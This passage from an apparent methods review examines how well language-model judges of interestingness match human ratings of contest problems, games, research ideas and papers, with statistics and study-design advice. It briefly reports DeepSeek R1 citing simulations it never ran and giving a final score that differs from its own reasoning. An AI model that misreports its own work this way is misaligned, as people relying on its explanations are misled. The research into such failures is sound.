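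The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of reasoning for contest problems they rated more interesting. The researchers suggest length could serve as a proxy for interest. But the models also wrote more about problems they rated harder, so length may reflect difficulty. The link between length and interest disappeared for the harder problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

This matters in an open-ended search because it is easy to make problems harder. One problem in the study is to compute 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, and its variant is to compute 999001 × 1001 − 999 × 1001001. A judge that rewards difficulty could endlessly favor versions with larger numbers, much like the repeated collecting tasks that OMNI's filter was meant to remove.

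### Predicting which games people expect to be fun

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 121 board games. In each game, two players take turns placing pieces on a grid, as in tic-tac-toe. The games vary in board size, the length of the row that ends the game and whether diagonals count. In some, a player who completes a row loses.

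Without playing the games, 246 people rated how fun each would be, on a scale from the least to the most fun game of this class. Each game received about 20 ratings. Another 238 people estimated the games' likely results. The game rated most fun has a 5 × 5 board, and a player who gets three in a row loses.

The split-half R² was 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for the expected result. If these figures also lack the correction for half-sized groups, the ceilings are about 0.87 and 0.95. The figure for fun is lower than the 0.72 for contest problems because fewer people rated each game. An R² of 0.60 implies a correlation of about 0.26 between two people's ratings of fun, the same as for the contest problems.

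Collins and colleagues also built a simple formula for predicting fun. A program that looks only one move ahead plays each game against itself. The formula then combines three features of the simulated games:

- how balanced and decisive they are;
- how much a thoughtful player gains over a random one;
- how long they last.

The formula's R² with people's average ratings was 0.57. Being fitted to human ratings gave the formula an advantage, but it is still a useful baseline because a language model that cannot match it adds little as a judge of these games.

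Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, gave the same games to nine language models. Models that had to answer immediately matched people's ratings of fun poorly. Those that wrote out their reasoning first did better, but more advanced models were not consistently closer to people's ratings. Changing the amount of reasoning for o3 and GPT-5 made little difference to the overall fit.

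The estimates of expected results suggest that a stronger model may match people less well partly because its estimates are closer to the results of perfect play. For the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, the R² with that result was 0.62 for people, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5. GPT-5's estimates were also further from people's than o3's were.

In one game, players try to get three in a row on a 5 × 5 board, but the first player can win only on a diagonal. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), people rated the first player's prospects at 0.12, while GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting rated them at 1. A judge that rates the first player as certain to win may also rate the game as less fun than beginners do, and that lower rating may be accurate for experts.

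Whether this counts as a mistake depends on whom the search should serve. Beginners' ratings are the right standard for games that beginners will choose from a description, but a weaker one for games that should stay interesting after long practice, because the raters had never played the games.

### Comparing the spread of ratings

Collins and colleagues show one game for which people's ratings of fun had two peaks, with one group expecting to enjoy it much more than the other. GPT-5 was one of the few models whose ratings for this game also had two peaks.

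*A Matter of Interest* uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how much a model's ratings differ from people's. For two sets of the same size, the researcher sorts each set from lowest to highest, pairs the ratings by rank and averages the absolute differences. Suppose four people rate a puzzle 20, 20, 80 and 80, and a model rates it 50 four times. Both sets average 50, but the distance between them is 30.

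The table shows the average distance between each model's interest ratings and people's, on the 100-point scale. It also shows the R² between each model's own interest and difficulty ratings.

| Model | Distance from people's ratings | R² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| QwQ 32B | 18.1 | 0.93 |
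| GPT-OSS 120B | 18.3 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 19.8 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 20.2 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.7 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 235B Instruct | 21.3 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Two random halves of the human sample were 9.5 apart. Each half had only about 16 ratings per problem, and samples that small differ by chance even when they come from the same population. Each model's 20 ratings were compared with about 31 human ratings. With samples of that size, a model whose ratings followed people's distribution exactly would have a distance of about 7.6. That figure is a fairer target than 9.5, and Mistral 7B is further from it than the published comparison suggests.

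Mistral 7B is a small, early model, and its closeness to people may not reflect an understanding of their tastes. The figures in the table come from a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At 0.3, Mistral 7B's distance rose to 19.0. Much of its human-like spread therefore came from randomness in how it answered the same question, whereas some of the disagreement among people comes from stable differences in taste.

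The researchers also tested all 4,083 combinations of two or more of the twelve models, drawing 30 ratings from each pool. The best pool combined o3 with the three Mistral models and had a distance of 9.07. The worst combined o3 and GPT-5, two models from the same company, and had a distance of 20.6.

Picking the best of thousands of combinations favors those that did well by chance, so the researchers repeated the selection on some of the problems and tested the chosen pool on the rest. The distance was still 9.13. This check may make the pool look somewhat better than it is, since a problem and its variant could fall in different parts of the data. A pool that matched people exactly would have a distance of about 6.8 for samples of this size, which is also better than 9.5.

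Pooling brings the range of scores closer to people's, but it doesn't show that any model represents a particular kind of person. A pool could contain the right number of high ratings for a geometry problem without showing which people like geometry.

Data cleaning can also remove real differences of opinion. For each game, Collins and colleagues dropped the 10% of ratings furthest from the average of the other participants. With 20 raters, that removes two people's ratings, which may reflect carelessness or unusual tastes. If ratings are normally distributed, this reduces their standard deviation by about a fifth. It also tends to raise the agreement between halves. Researchers who want to compare distributions should exclude raters for failing attention checks, not for disagreeing with the majority.

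### Comparing the reasons

People and models may give similar scores for different reasons. *A Matter of Interest* examined this with 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They rated eleven features, such as an elegant solution, a surprising result or a link to other areas of mathematics, by how important each generally is to making a problem interesting. Answers for each feature ranged from "not important" to "very important".

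Each model answered the same questions 50 times. For any one feature, most models used only one or two levels of the scale. Only Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B came close to the competitors' range of answers, and random variation in their answers may partly explain this.

Each competitor also rated four past Olympiad problems. The reasons they chose most often for finding a problem interesting were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution, all of which are distinct from difficulty. Most problems received only one or two ratings, so the researchers could not compare models with competitors problem by problem, and the study's evidence on individual problems comes entirely from the crowd workers.

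For the games, Collins and colleagues used o3 to label which factors six of the models mentioned when they reasoned about fun. Nearly every answer mentioned challenge and strategic richness. Depending on the model, 48% to 86% of answers mentioned balance and 53% to 91% mentioned length. Both helped predict human ratings, so leaving them out may explain some of the models' errors.

However, a model's written reasons may not be the basis of its score. DeepSeek R1 considered a game on a 4 × 9 board in which four in a row wins. It reasoned as though pieces stacked in columns, as in Connect 4, although players of this game may use any empty square. It reached a rating of 45 in its reasoning but gave 38 as its final answer. It also cited simulations showing that the first player wins about 75% of the time, although its reasoning contained no simulations.

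### What to report besides a correlation of averages

To find out whether a judge tracks anything besides difficulty, researchers can report a partial correlation. This is the correlation between the judge's and people's ratings of interest after removing what difficulty predicts in each. If *J* is the judge's rating of interest, *H* is people's rating of interest and *D* is people's rating of difficulty, it equals

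r(JH, without D) = (r_JH − r_JD × r_HD) / √((1 − r_JD²)(1 − r_HD²)).

Suppose people's ratings of interest correlate at 0.80 with both difficulty and a judge's ratings. The partial correlation between the judge's and people's ratings, controlling for difficulty, is 0.21 if the judge's ratings correlate at 0.95 with difficulty, and 0.67 if they correlate at 0.60. The ordinary correlation is 0.80 in both cases, and a program that reported only difficulty would also reach 0.80.

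The ordinary correlation is still worth reporting, since some people enjoy a problem because it is hard. People may also prefer a moderate challenge to a trivial or hopeless one, so the analysis should allow for a curved relationship, for example by including the square of difficulty. Estimating a partial correlation precisely requires many artifacts. With 18 problems, the standard error is about 0.27, too large to distinguish a correlation of 0.21 from zero. With 121 games, it is about 0.09.

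When comparing the spread of ratings, researchers should report the difference in averages separately from the Wasserstein distance. A judge that rates every problem 20 points higher than people do has a distance of 20 even if its ratings vary exactly as theirs do. Subtracting a constant corrects that error, but it can't supply the ratings of a group of people that the judge fails to reproduce. The human baseline should use samples of the same size as the comparison with the judge.

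Making small, deliberate changes to a problem or game is a better way to test why the judge rates it as it does than relying on the judge's own explanation. The variants in *A Matter of Interest* can be used for this. If larger numbers raise the judge's rating of a problem but not people's ratings, the judge is giving credit for something that people do not value. The same method works for games. A researcher could lengthen the board or give one player an advantage, then check whether the judge's ratings and people's ratings move in the same direction.

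## Comparing the judge with researchers on ideas and hypotheses

Studies usually test judges of research ideas and hypotheses against expert ratings. They can collect only a few ratings per idea, which limits what they can show about a judge.

### How far reviewers agree about an idea

Reviewers must judge a research idea from a plan alone, without the results that a finished paper reports. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 79 researchers to review proposals in natural language processing. Other researchers had written some of the proposals and an AI agent had generated the rest, but the reviewers did not know which were which. Each idea received two to four reviews, which took an average of 32 minutes each.

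Reviewers gave each idea an overall score and separate scores for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement but only 0.10 with feasibility, so it is fairly close to a rating of interest.

Si and colleagues measured agreement by randomly splitting each idea's reviewers into two groups. They used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other group's scores also separated them. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers about language models submitted to the ICLR conference in 2024. Si and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the ideas' lack of experimental results. Conference reviewers also discuss the papers, which brings their scores closer together and may explain some of the gap.

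If scores are roughly normally distributed, 56.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12 between the two groups. The published standard deviations imply that two reviewers' excitement scores for the same idea correlate at only about 0.1. With just over two reviews per idea, even a perfect judge's scores could therefore correlate at only about 0.45 with the average excitement score.

The researchers also tested five model judges on the ideas that all the reviewers together had placed in the top and bottom quarters. The best judge, Claude 3.5 comparing ideas in pairs, scored 53.3%, and the worst scored 43.3%. All five percentages are multiples of 1/60, so the test probably used about 60 ideas. That gives a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish any of the judges from guessing or from the reviewers' 56.1%. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones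 tested.

The study also tested the judge on the job it would do in a search, which is choosing ideas. Reviewers scored the AI ideas that the Claude judge had ranked highest and another set that a person had picked from the AI's output. The judge's set received an average overall score of 4.85 and the person's set 5.34, a difference of about two standard errors. This suggests that the person was better at choosing ideas that reviewers would like.

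### Predicting what one researcher finds interesting

Researchers have different interests, so a judge could also try to predict what a particular person will like. Gu and Krenn (2024) tested this in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* with SciMuse, a system that writes ideas for individual scientists. GPT-4 received the titles of recent papers by two researchers and proposed a joint project. One of the two then rated the idea from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting").

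The raters were 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organization, and 104 of them worked in the natural sciences. They rated 4,451 ideas, with an average rating of 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 37% of ideas received, while 25% received a 4 or 5. The raters were willing to call ideas dull, unlike the people in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, who called nearly every photograph interesting.

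GPT-4o ranked 2,996 of the ideas without seeing any ratings. In each of about 22,000 contests, it received two random ideas and some paper titles by the researcher who had rated each one. It then had to say which idea its rater would find more interesting. Gu and Krenn turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every idea started with a rating of 1400. In the standard form of Elo, the expected result for idea A against idea B is

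E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and after the contest A's rating changes to

R_A + K × (S_A − E_A).

R_A and R_B are the ratings before the contest, S_A is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and K scales the change in rating. With K = 32, an idea that beats another with the same rating gains 16 points. An idea rated 200 points higher than its opponent gains about 8 points if it wins and drops about 24 if it loses.

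Elo uses the same kind of curve as the Bradley–Terry model but updates the ratings after each contest instead of fitting all the contests together. The order of the contests therefore affects the final ranking. Each idea took part in only about 15 contests, which adds some noise.

The main measure of success was the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly drawn idea rated 4 or 5 above a randomly drawn idea rated 3 or lower. This is the same as pairwise accuracy on such pairs, and guessing gives 50%.

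A search keeps only the best candidates, so Gu and Krenn also measured how many of the top five ideas had ratings of 4 or 5. They compared the language models with a small neural network trained on the human ratings. The network used features of the two scientific concepts behind each idea, such as how often papers mentioning them were cited, and of the relation between the two researchers' fields. Its inputs did not include the text of the idea.

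| Method | AUC | Share of the top five rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| Neural network without the text | 63.2% | 49.2% |
| Random choice | 50% | 24.2% |

Choosing GPT-4o's top five nearly doubles the share of interesting ideas. The neural network did at least as well at the top of the list, so a method can pick out promising ideas from their topics alone.

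The network's result may partly reflect differences between raters. The researchers randomly assigned individual ideas to training and testing, so the same person's ratings could appear in both. Features of that person's field could then help the network identify a generous rater.

Closeness to the rater's own work also helps predict interest. Ratings tended to be lower when the two researchers' fields were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Under a normal approximation, ranking ideas by closeness alone would give an AUC of about 61%. GPT-4o's input included the rater's paper titles, so it could have used the same cue. A search that rewards closeness would keep producing small variations on what each researcher already does.

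### Why SciMuse has no noise ceiling

Only one person rated each idea. Gu and Krenn explain that early ideas can be sensitive and that showing one to several groups could cause disputes about who had it first. Without a second rating, nobody can calculate how well a perfect judge would have done.

Because the ideas were personal, the most useful second rating would have come from the same person some weeks later. A judge that predicted each rater's stable taste perfectly would reach an AUC of about 91% if repeated ratings by the same person correlated at 0.7, and about 77% if they correlated at 0.3. GPT-4o's AUC of 67.4% is fairly close to 77% but far below 91%.

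Another problem is that some raters score more generously than others. GPT-4o compared ideas that different people had rated, so it could choose the better idea and still be marked wrong because a severe rater had scored that idea. Calculating the AUC separately for each rater and then averaging would remove this problem. The raters scored about 27 of the ranked ideas each, which is enough to calculate an average for the group but not a precise result for any one rater.

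### Interest and predicted citations

SciMuse also gives an early indication of whether ideas that interest researchers are likely to be influential. Gu and Krenn built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together in a paper's title or abstract. A machine-learning model then predicted which unlinked pairs would gain at least ten citations within three years.

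GPT-4 based some ideas on pairs with high predicted citations and others on random pairs. The first kind received an average rating of 2.35 and the second 2.45, a difference of 1.94 standard errors. If the two kinds were equally interesting, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time. A third kind, for which GPT-4 received only the paper titles, averaged 2.41.

This is weak evidence of a small difference, but other results from the study fit it. When the concept from the rater's own field had more citations, predicted impact was higher and the rater's interest was lower. Well-known topics may attract citations because many people work on them, but seem too familiar to an expert. The study used only predicted citations, and nobody had carried out the ideas, so it does not show that interesting ideas have less influence.

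### When experts and judges prefer different questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested newer models on research questions, which involve no choice of method. Their collection, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions from 746 recent computer science papers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, reconstructing them from each paper's contributions and the gaps in earlier work that the paper addressed.

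Several models then read the earlier papers and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 on qualities including non-obviousness, which is only part of interestingness. For non-obviousness, a 0 meant a trivial follow-up that any reader would propose, and a 3 meant a striking or unexpected angle.

For 50 cases, two experts compared the published authors' question with one by GPT-5.5, without knowing which was which.

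| Evaluator | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

Expert 1 clearly preferred the authors' questions. Expert 2 chose them 28 times and GPT-5.5's 19 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two experts gave the same verdict in 60% of cases and the two judges in 52%. Agreement between an expert and a judge ranged from 22% to 40%. Given their overall preferences, Expert 1 and Gemini would agree in 18.5% of cases by chance, and they actually agreed in 22%, so their Cohen's kappa is

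κ = (0.220 − 0.185) / (1 − 0.185) ≈ 0.04.

The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.21 for the two experts, 0.09 for the two judges and 0.03 to 0.06 for the four pairs of an expert and a judge. The judges' verdicts therefore gave almost no information about which of the 50 authors' questions an expert would prefer. The experts' agreement with each other was also low and, with a standard error of about 0.14 for 50 cases, is not clearly above chance.

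Kappa does not count a difference in overall preference as disagreement. It should therefore appear alongside the table above, which shows that Gemini and Expert 1 had nearly opposite preferences.

### What choosing the best of five does to the result

The judges' preference for GPT-5.5 is less informative than it looks because GPT-5.5 had five chances to win. Each judge scored the authors' question and GPT-5.5's five questions, and GPT-5.5 won if any of them scored higher than the authors' question.

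If a judge scored each of the six questions 0, 1, 2 or 3 at random, the best generated score would be higher than the authors' score in 68% of cases, equal in 25% and lower in 7%. The two real judges averaged 67%, 20% and 13%. These figures therefore do not show that the judges preferred a typical GPT-5.5 question to the authors' question.

The judges' results depended on which model had written the questions, so they were not scoring at random. Across the whole collection, GPT-5.5's best question beat the authors' in 79% of Gemini's comparisons, while the best question from Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, did so in 40%. Qwen's 40% is well below 68%, which suggests that Gemini usually rated Qwen's questions below the authors'.

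The experts saw only one of GPT-5.5's five questions. Sinhahajari and colleagues describe it as the best of the five but do not report whose scores selected it. If Gemini's scores did, Gemini had an obvious advantage in agreeing with the choice. If each judge's highest score was used, the two judges may have scored different questions highest, and the experts may have seen a question that one judge ranked lower.

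If a judge selected the question, Expert 1's frequent rejections would suggest that the judge was poor at finding the one this expert would like most. Selection itself would not explain the rejections. To compare typical questions fairly, researchers could choose one of the five at random and show the same pair to everyone. To test how well the judge selects, they could ask experts to rank all six.

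The results also depended on whether the judges scored the questions separately or together. When they scored each question separately, both judges put GPT-5.5's best question above the authors' in 27% of cases. When they scored all six together, they did so in 49%, mainly because there were fewer ties. A search should use its judge in the same format that researchers checked.

### Asking explicitly about narrowness

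The experts said that many generated questions were narrow and too closely tied to the earlier papers. One case concerned AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. GPT-5.5 asked how to change the program to learn shogi under a particular rule. The authors asked how to use tree search, AlphaZero's technique for looking ahead, in training language models to reason. Both judges preferred GPT-5.5's question, although both experts preferred the authors'.

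Sinhahajari and colleagues then asked the judges to score how much each question depended on the earlier paper's own methods, data or results. Gemini rated the authors' question as less dependent in 82% of the same 50 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The judges could therefore detect narrowness when asked about it, even though they had given narrow questions high scores for non-obviousness.

The researchers also report that these verdicts matched Expert 1's choices in 72% and 76% of cases, and conclude that narrowness is closely related to what experts consider obvious. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78% of cases, and the kappas, which correct for chance agreement, are only 0.19 and 0.16. The verdicts matched Expert 2's choices in 46% and 50% of cases, with kappa slightly below zero. The experts' comments give a good reason to measure narrowness,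 but these data do not show that it explains their individual choices.

The instructions probably caused some of the narrowness. They required the models to write specific questions and not to introduce themes from outside the supplied papers. The people who wrote the published papers had no such restriction. When the researchers removed these instructions, Gemini's questions became about as broad as those in the published papers. The judge's scores for originality and non-obviousness fell, which suggests that it had been giving higher scores for specific detail.

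Two experts then compared 50 of the new questions with the authors' questions and still preferred the authors' in 62% and 56% of cases. The judges chose Gemini's questions in 50% and 40%. Kappa was about 0.17 between the experts and 0.42 between the judges, but only 0.01 to 0.06 between an expert and a judge. Two judges can therefore agree fairly well with each other without predicting the experts' choices.

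### Whether "interesting" is too vague to measure

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) argues that interestingness is the wrong target because people use the word inconsistently. Its system searches a dataset for discoveries. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and reads the result. The search then favors lines of hypotheses that have earned high rewards, while still trying some it has explored less.

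The main reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a test result changes the model's belief. The system first asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. It then asks 30 more times with the test result in the prompt. If *n* is 30, *k* is the number of "true" answers before the test and *m* is the number afterwards, the estimated beliefs are

before = (1 + k) / (2 + n), after = (1 + k + m) / (2 + 2n).

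Each is the average of a probability distribution over how likely the data are to support the hypothesis. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

BS = D_KL(P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ)).

Here θ is the probability that the data support the hypothesis. A result counts as surprising only if the average belief moves from one side of 0.5 to the other. Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 27 times before the test and never afterwards. Its belief falls from 0.88 to 0.45, so the result counts. If it still answers "true" 6 times afterwards, its belief falls only to 0.55 and the result does not count.

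Agarwal and colleagues compared this reward with three simpler ones. They asked GPT-4o repeatedly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers to each question as a reward. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject then evaluated each hypothesis. The table shows the evaluators' average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

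| Reward that guided the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o asked about usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

People's surprise depended strongly on the reward, but their interest barely changed with it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from this that interestingness and usefulness lack a clear meaning, so automatic versions of them are probably poor guides for a search.

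At least three other explanations are possible. The first is that the question put to people could not separate good hypotheses from merely acceptable ones. People saw one hypothesis at a time and answered "Do you think this hypothesis is interesting?" on a slider labeled "False" at 0, "Unsure" at 0.5 and "True" at 1. This is a yes/no question with room to express confidence, so someone who finds both a decent hypothesis and an outstanding one interesting can put both near 1. Averages of about 0.75 fit this explanation better than they fit random answering, which would average about 0.5.

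The rewards may also have saturated. If GPT-4o called nearly every hypothesis interesting, the hypotheses all earned about the same reward, which gave the search little guidance. They might then have been equally interesting because the judge hardly influenced which ones the system explored.

Finally, people rated interest without knowing how the tests had turned out, so the survey could not detect whether a dull hypothesis became interesting when it turned out to be false. The survey also asked whether it would be useful to know if a hypothesis was true, which makes sense only for someone who has not seen the result. Surprise does depend on the result. None of the published survey questions is directly about surprise, so it was probably derived by comparing people's beliefs with the results. Bayesian surprise selects hypotheses in a very similar way, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

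Knowing how much raters agreed would help decide among these explanations. People would disagree about which hypotheses were interesting if the word had no shared meaning, whereas most people would give most hypotheses high scores if the question was too easy to answer with "yes". Agarwal and colleagues report agreement of 0.51 to 0.71 for surprise, depending on how well raters knew the subject, but they don't report agreement for interest.

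The researchers later found a similar problem with their questions to the model. According to their February 2026 update, repeated true/false answers exaggerate moderate beliefs, because a model that considers a hypothesis fairly likely may answer "true" almost every time. They replaced the two answers with five, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and let the model decline to answer. It would be sensible to try the same change on the question about interest before giving up on the concept.

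Raters can also compare ideas directly. In a small test by Gu and Krenn, three group leaders compared 180 pairs of ideas by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o's idea in 61% of pairs and GPT-4's in 31%. When six group leaders used the five-point scale, ideas by the much newer GPT-5.2 averaged 2.58 and those by GPT-4 averaged 2.50, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The two tests used different models and raters, but they suggest that people comparing pairs can make distinctions that ratings on a scale may not capture.

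### What an expert study should include

An expert study should start with a random sample of everything the system generated, including ideas the judge rejected. A sample of only the judge's top-rated ideas cannot show whether the judge rejected better ones. To test how useful the judge is in practice, researchers can also add three equal-sized groups: the judge's top choices, an expert's top choices and ideas chosen at random. Other experts then rate all three groups without knowing how each idea was selected.

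At least three experts should rate each idea independently. If ideas are too sensitive to share widely, one person can rate them more than once, and the consistency of those ratings can still be used to estimate how accurately a judge could predict that person's taste at best.

Experts should mainly judge interest itself, for example by choosing which of two ideas more deserves further thought. They can then rate novelty, narrowness, feasibility and closeness to their own work separately. For hypotheses that the system has already tested, they should rate interest before and after seeing the result. The judge should receive the same pairs, information and question.

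The number of pairs a study needs depends on how accurate the judge is likely to be. The table shows roughly how many independent pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge from guessing at the usual 5% significance level.

| Judge's true agreement with an expert | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 50 |
| 60% | 200 |
| 55% | 780 |

The experts in RQ-Bench agreed with each other in 60% and 54% of cases, so 50 pairs were too few to test a judge that was about as good as another expert. Comparing two judges with similar accuracy usually takes even more pairs.

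The results should also include simple baselines, such as always choosing the same source, choosing the idea closest to the expert's own papers, and predicting interest from the topic alone.

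## Testing the judge on papers whose later influence is known

A retrospective test gives a judge papers as they first appeared and compares its verdicts with the papers' later influence. It requires no new ratings, so it can cover thousands of papers. However, the choice of dates, paper pairs and scoring method can make the same judge look mediocre or excellent.

### The steps

1. Choose a past date. Build and tune the judge only with information from before that date, and test it on papers from after it.
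2. Show the judge only what a reader could have seen when each paper appeared, usually the title and abstract. Leave out the journal that later published it, any awards and all citation counts.
3. Match papers by field and publication time.
4. Define influence and fix the period over which to count it.
5. Ask the judge the same question it answers in the search, and score its answers.
6. Compare its score with those of human reviewers who judged the papers before the outcome was known, and with simple baselines that do not use a language model.

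Keeping to the chosen date takes care because influence builds up over years. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the citations of arXiv papers from each paper's publication date and an embedding of its title and abstract. For a test set in 2021, they used only citations that existed by then, so a paper from early 2017 could supply its citation counts after one to four years, but not after five.

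In a test on papers from the first months of 2021, whose five-year counts were complete by April 2026, the network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with those counts. But the model that produced the embeddings is newer than the test papers, so even this procedure doesn't fully exclude leakage.

Matching prevents a judge from scoring well just by knowing which fields cite most or which papers have had longest to collect citations. Li and Jacobson measure influence on a logarithmic scale, as

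ln(1 + C_n),

where C_n is the number of citations in a paper's first *n* years. The choice of *n* limits what the test can show. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found that citation counts after 12 and 17 months ranked papers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.992. But neither period is long enough to show which papers people still use a decade later.

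### The worked case: SciJudgeBench

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciJudgeBench, a collection of pairs of arXiv papers in which one paper has clearly more citations. The papers in each pair come from the same subfield and about the same time. The judge sees their titles, abstracts and publication dates and predicts which has more citations. The prompt does not mention interestingness, so the benchmark measures skill at predicting citations.

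The training set has 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024, and 83% of the pairs are from physics. For each pair, the model being trained writes eight answers, each with its reasoning and a choice of paper. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it chooses the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

Tong and colleagues call the resulting models Scientific Judge. The version with 30 billion parameters was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, was right on 81.6%, or 11 fewer pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored higher in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, while the trained judge scored higher in mathematics and physics.

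The table shows the 30B model's accuracy before and after training. Two of the tests use review scores or online attention as the standard instead of citations.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
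| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology papers from the bioRxiv archive | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

### When an answer counts as correct

The judge compares every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A judge that guesses independently each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first paper scores 0%. A judge that follows a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as choosing the longer title, scores about 50%.

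This rule rightly penalizes judges that are swayed by order, but it makes gains from training hard to interpret. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the judge is right in both orders, and *f* the share on which the order decides its answer. In each of the latter pairs it is right once and wrong once, so

pairwise accuracy = c + f/2.

The smallest model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. The first score is far below independent guessing, so the order of the papers probably decided most of the model's answers, although a model this small may also have failed to answer in the required format. If order caused all its failures before training, its pairwise accuracy was then about 53%. After training, it was between 61.9% and 81%. Pairwise accuracy would therefore have risen by only 9 to 28 points, and the rest of the reported 56.6-point gain would have come from reduced position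 bias.

The same uncertainty affects the 30B model. Its pairwise accuracy was between 69.7% and about 85% before training, and between 82.7% and about 91% afterwards. These ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the 13-point gain how much better the model became at telling papers apart. If the order of the papers caused half of its failures both before and after training, pairwise accuracy rose by about 10 points.

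Researchers can settle this by reporting how often the judge's answer changes with the order of the papers. During a search, they can also handle position bias without training by asking the judge once in each order and treating a changed answer as a tie.

To evaluate a separate model that proposes research ideas, Tong and colleagues had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on which of two papers would have more citations. The majority was right on 84.4% of SciJudgeBench pairs. This is higher than Scientific Judge's score, but the two are not comparable because the scoring rules differ. In the voting procedure, each model sees a pair in only one random order, so an answer that depends on the order can still earn credit.

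### How the required gap makes pairs easier

In the main test, the more cited paper in each pair has at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. A paper with 40 citations can be paired with one that has 5, but not with one that has 30. The training pairs are closer, with a gap of at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count.

There is a good reason to require a gap. A citation count depends partly on luck, so a lead of two or three citations says little about which paper matters more. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the citations it could be *expected* to receive,

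I_N(p) = E[c_1(p)] + E[c_2(p)] + … + E[c_N(p)],

where c_t(p) is the number of new citations in year *t*. Each paper has only one actual history, so nobody can observe this expectation or calculate a noise ceiling from repeated histories, as one can from repeated ratings. A large gap makes it more likely that the paper with more citations also had the higher expected number.

The gap in citations also removes the hard comparisons. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.6 with the logarithm of citations, and both are normally distributed. The judge would choose the more cited of two random papers about 70% of the time. If the test included only pairs at least one standard deviation apart on that log scale, the same judge would be right about 82% of the time.

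Huang and Zhou measured a similar effect using reviewers' scores as the standard. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ordered 64.5% of all pairs of papers correctly, and more than 75% of pairs whose review scores differed by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale.

An open-ended search often has to choose between similar candidates, so accuracy on pairs of papers with wide gaps in later influence overstates how well the judge would do in such a search. Reporting accuracy separately for narrow, medium and wide gaps would be more informative.

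### Whether the skill carries over

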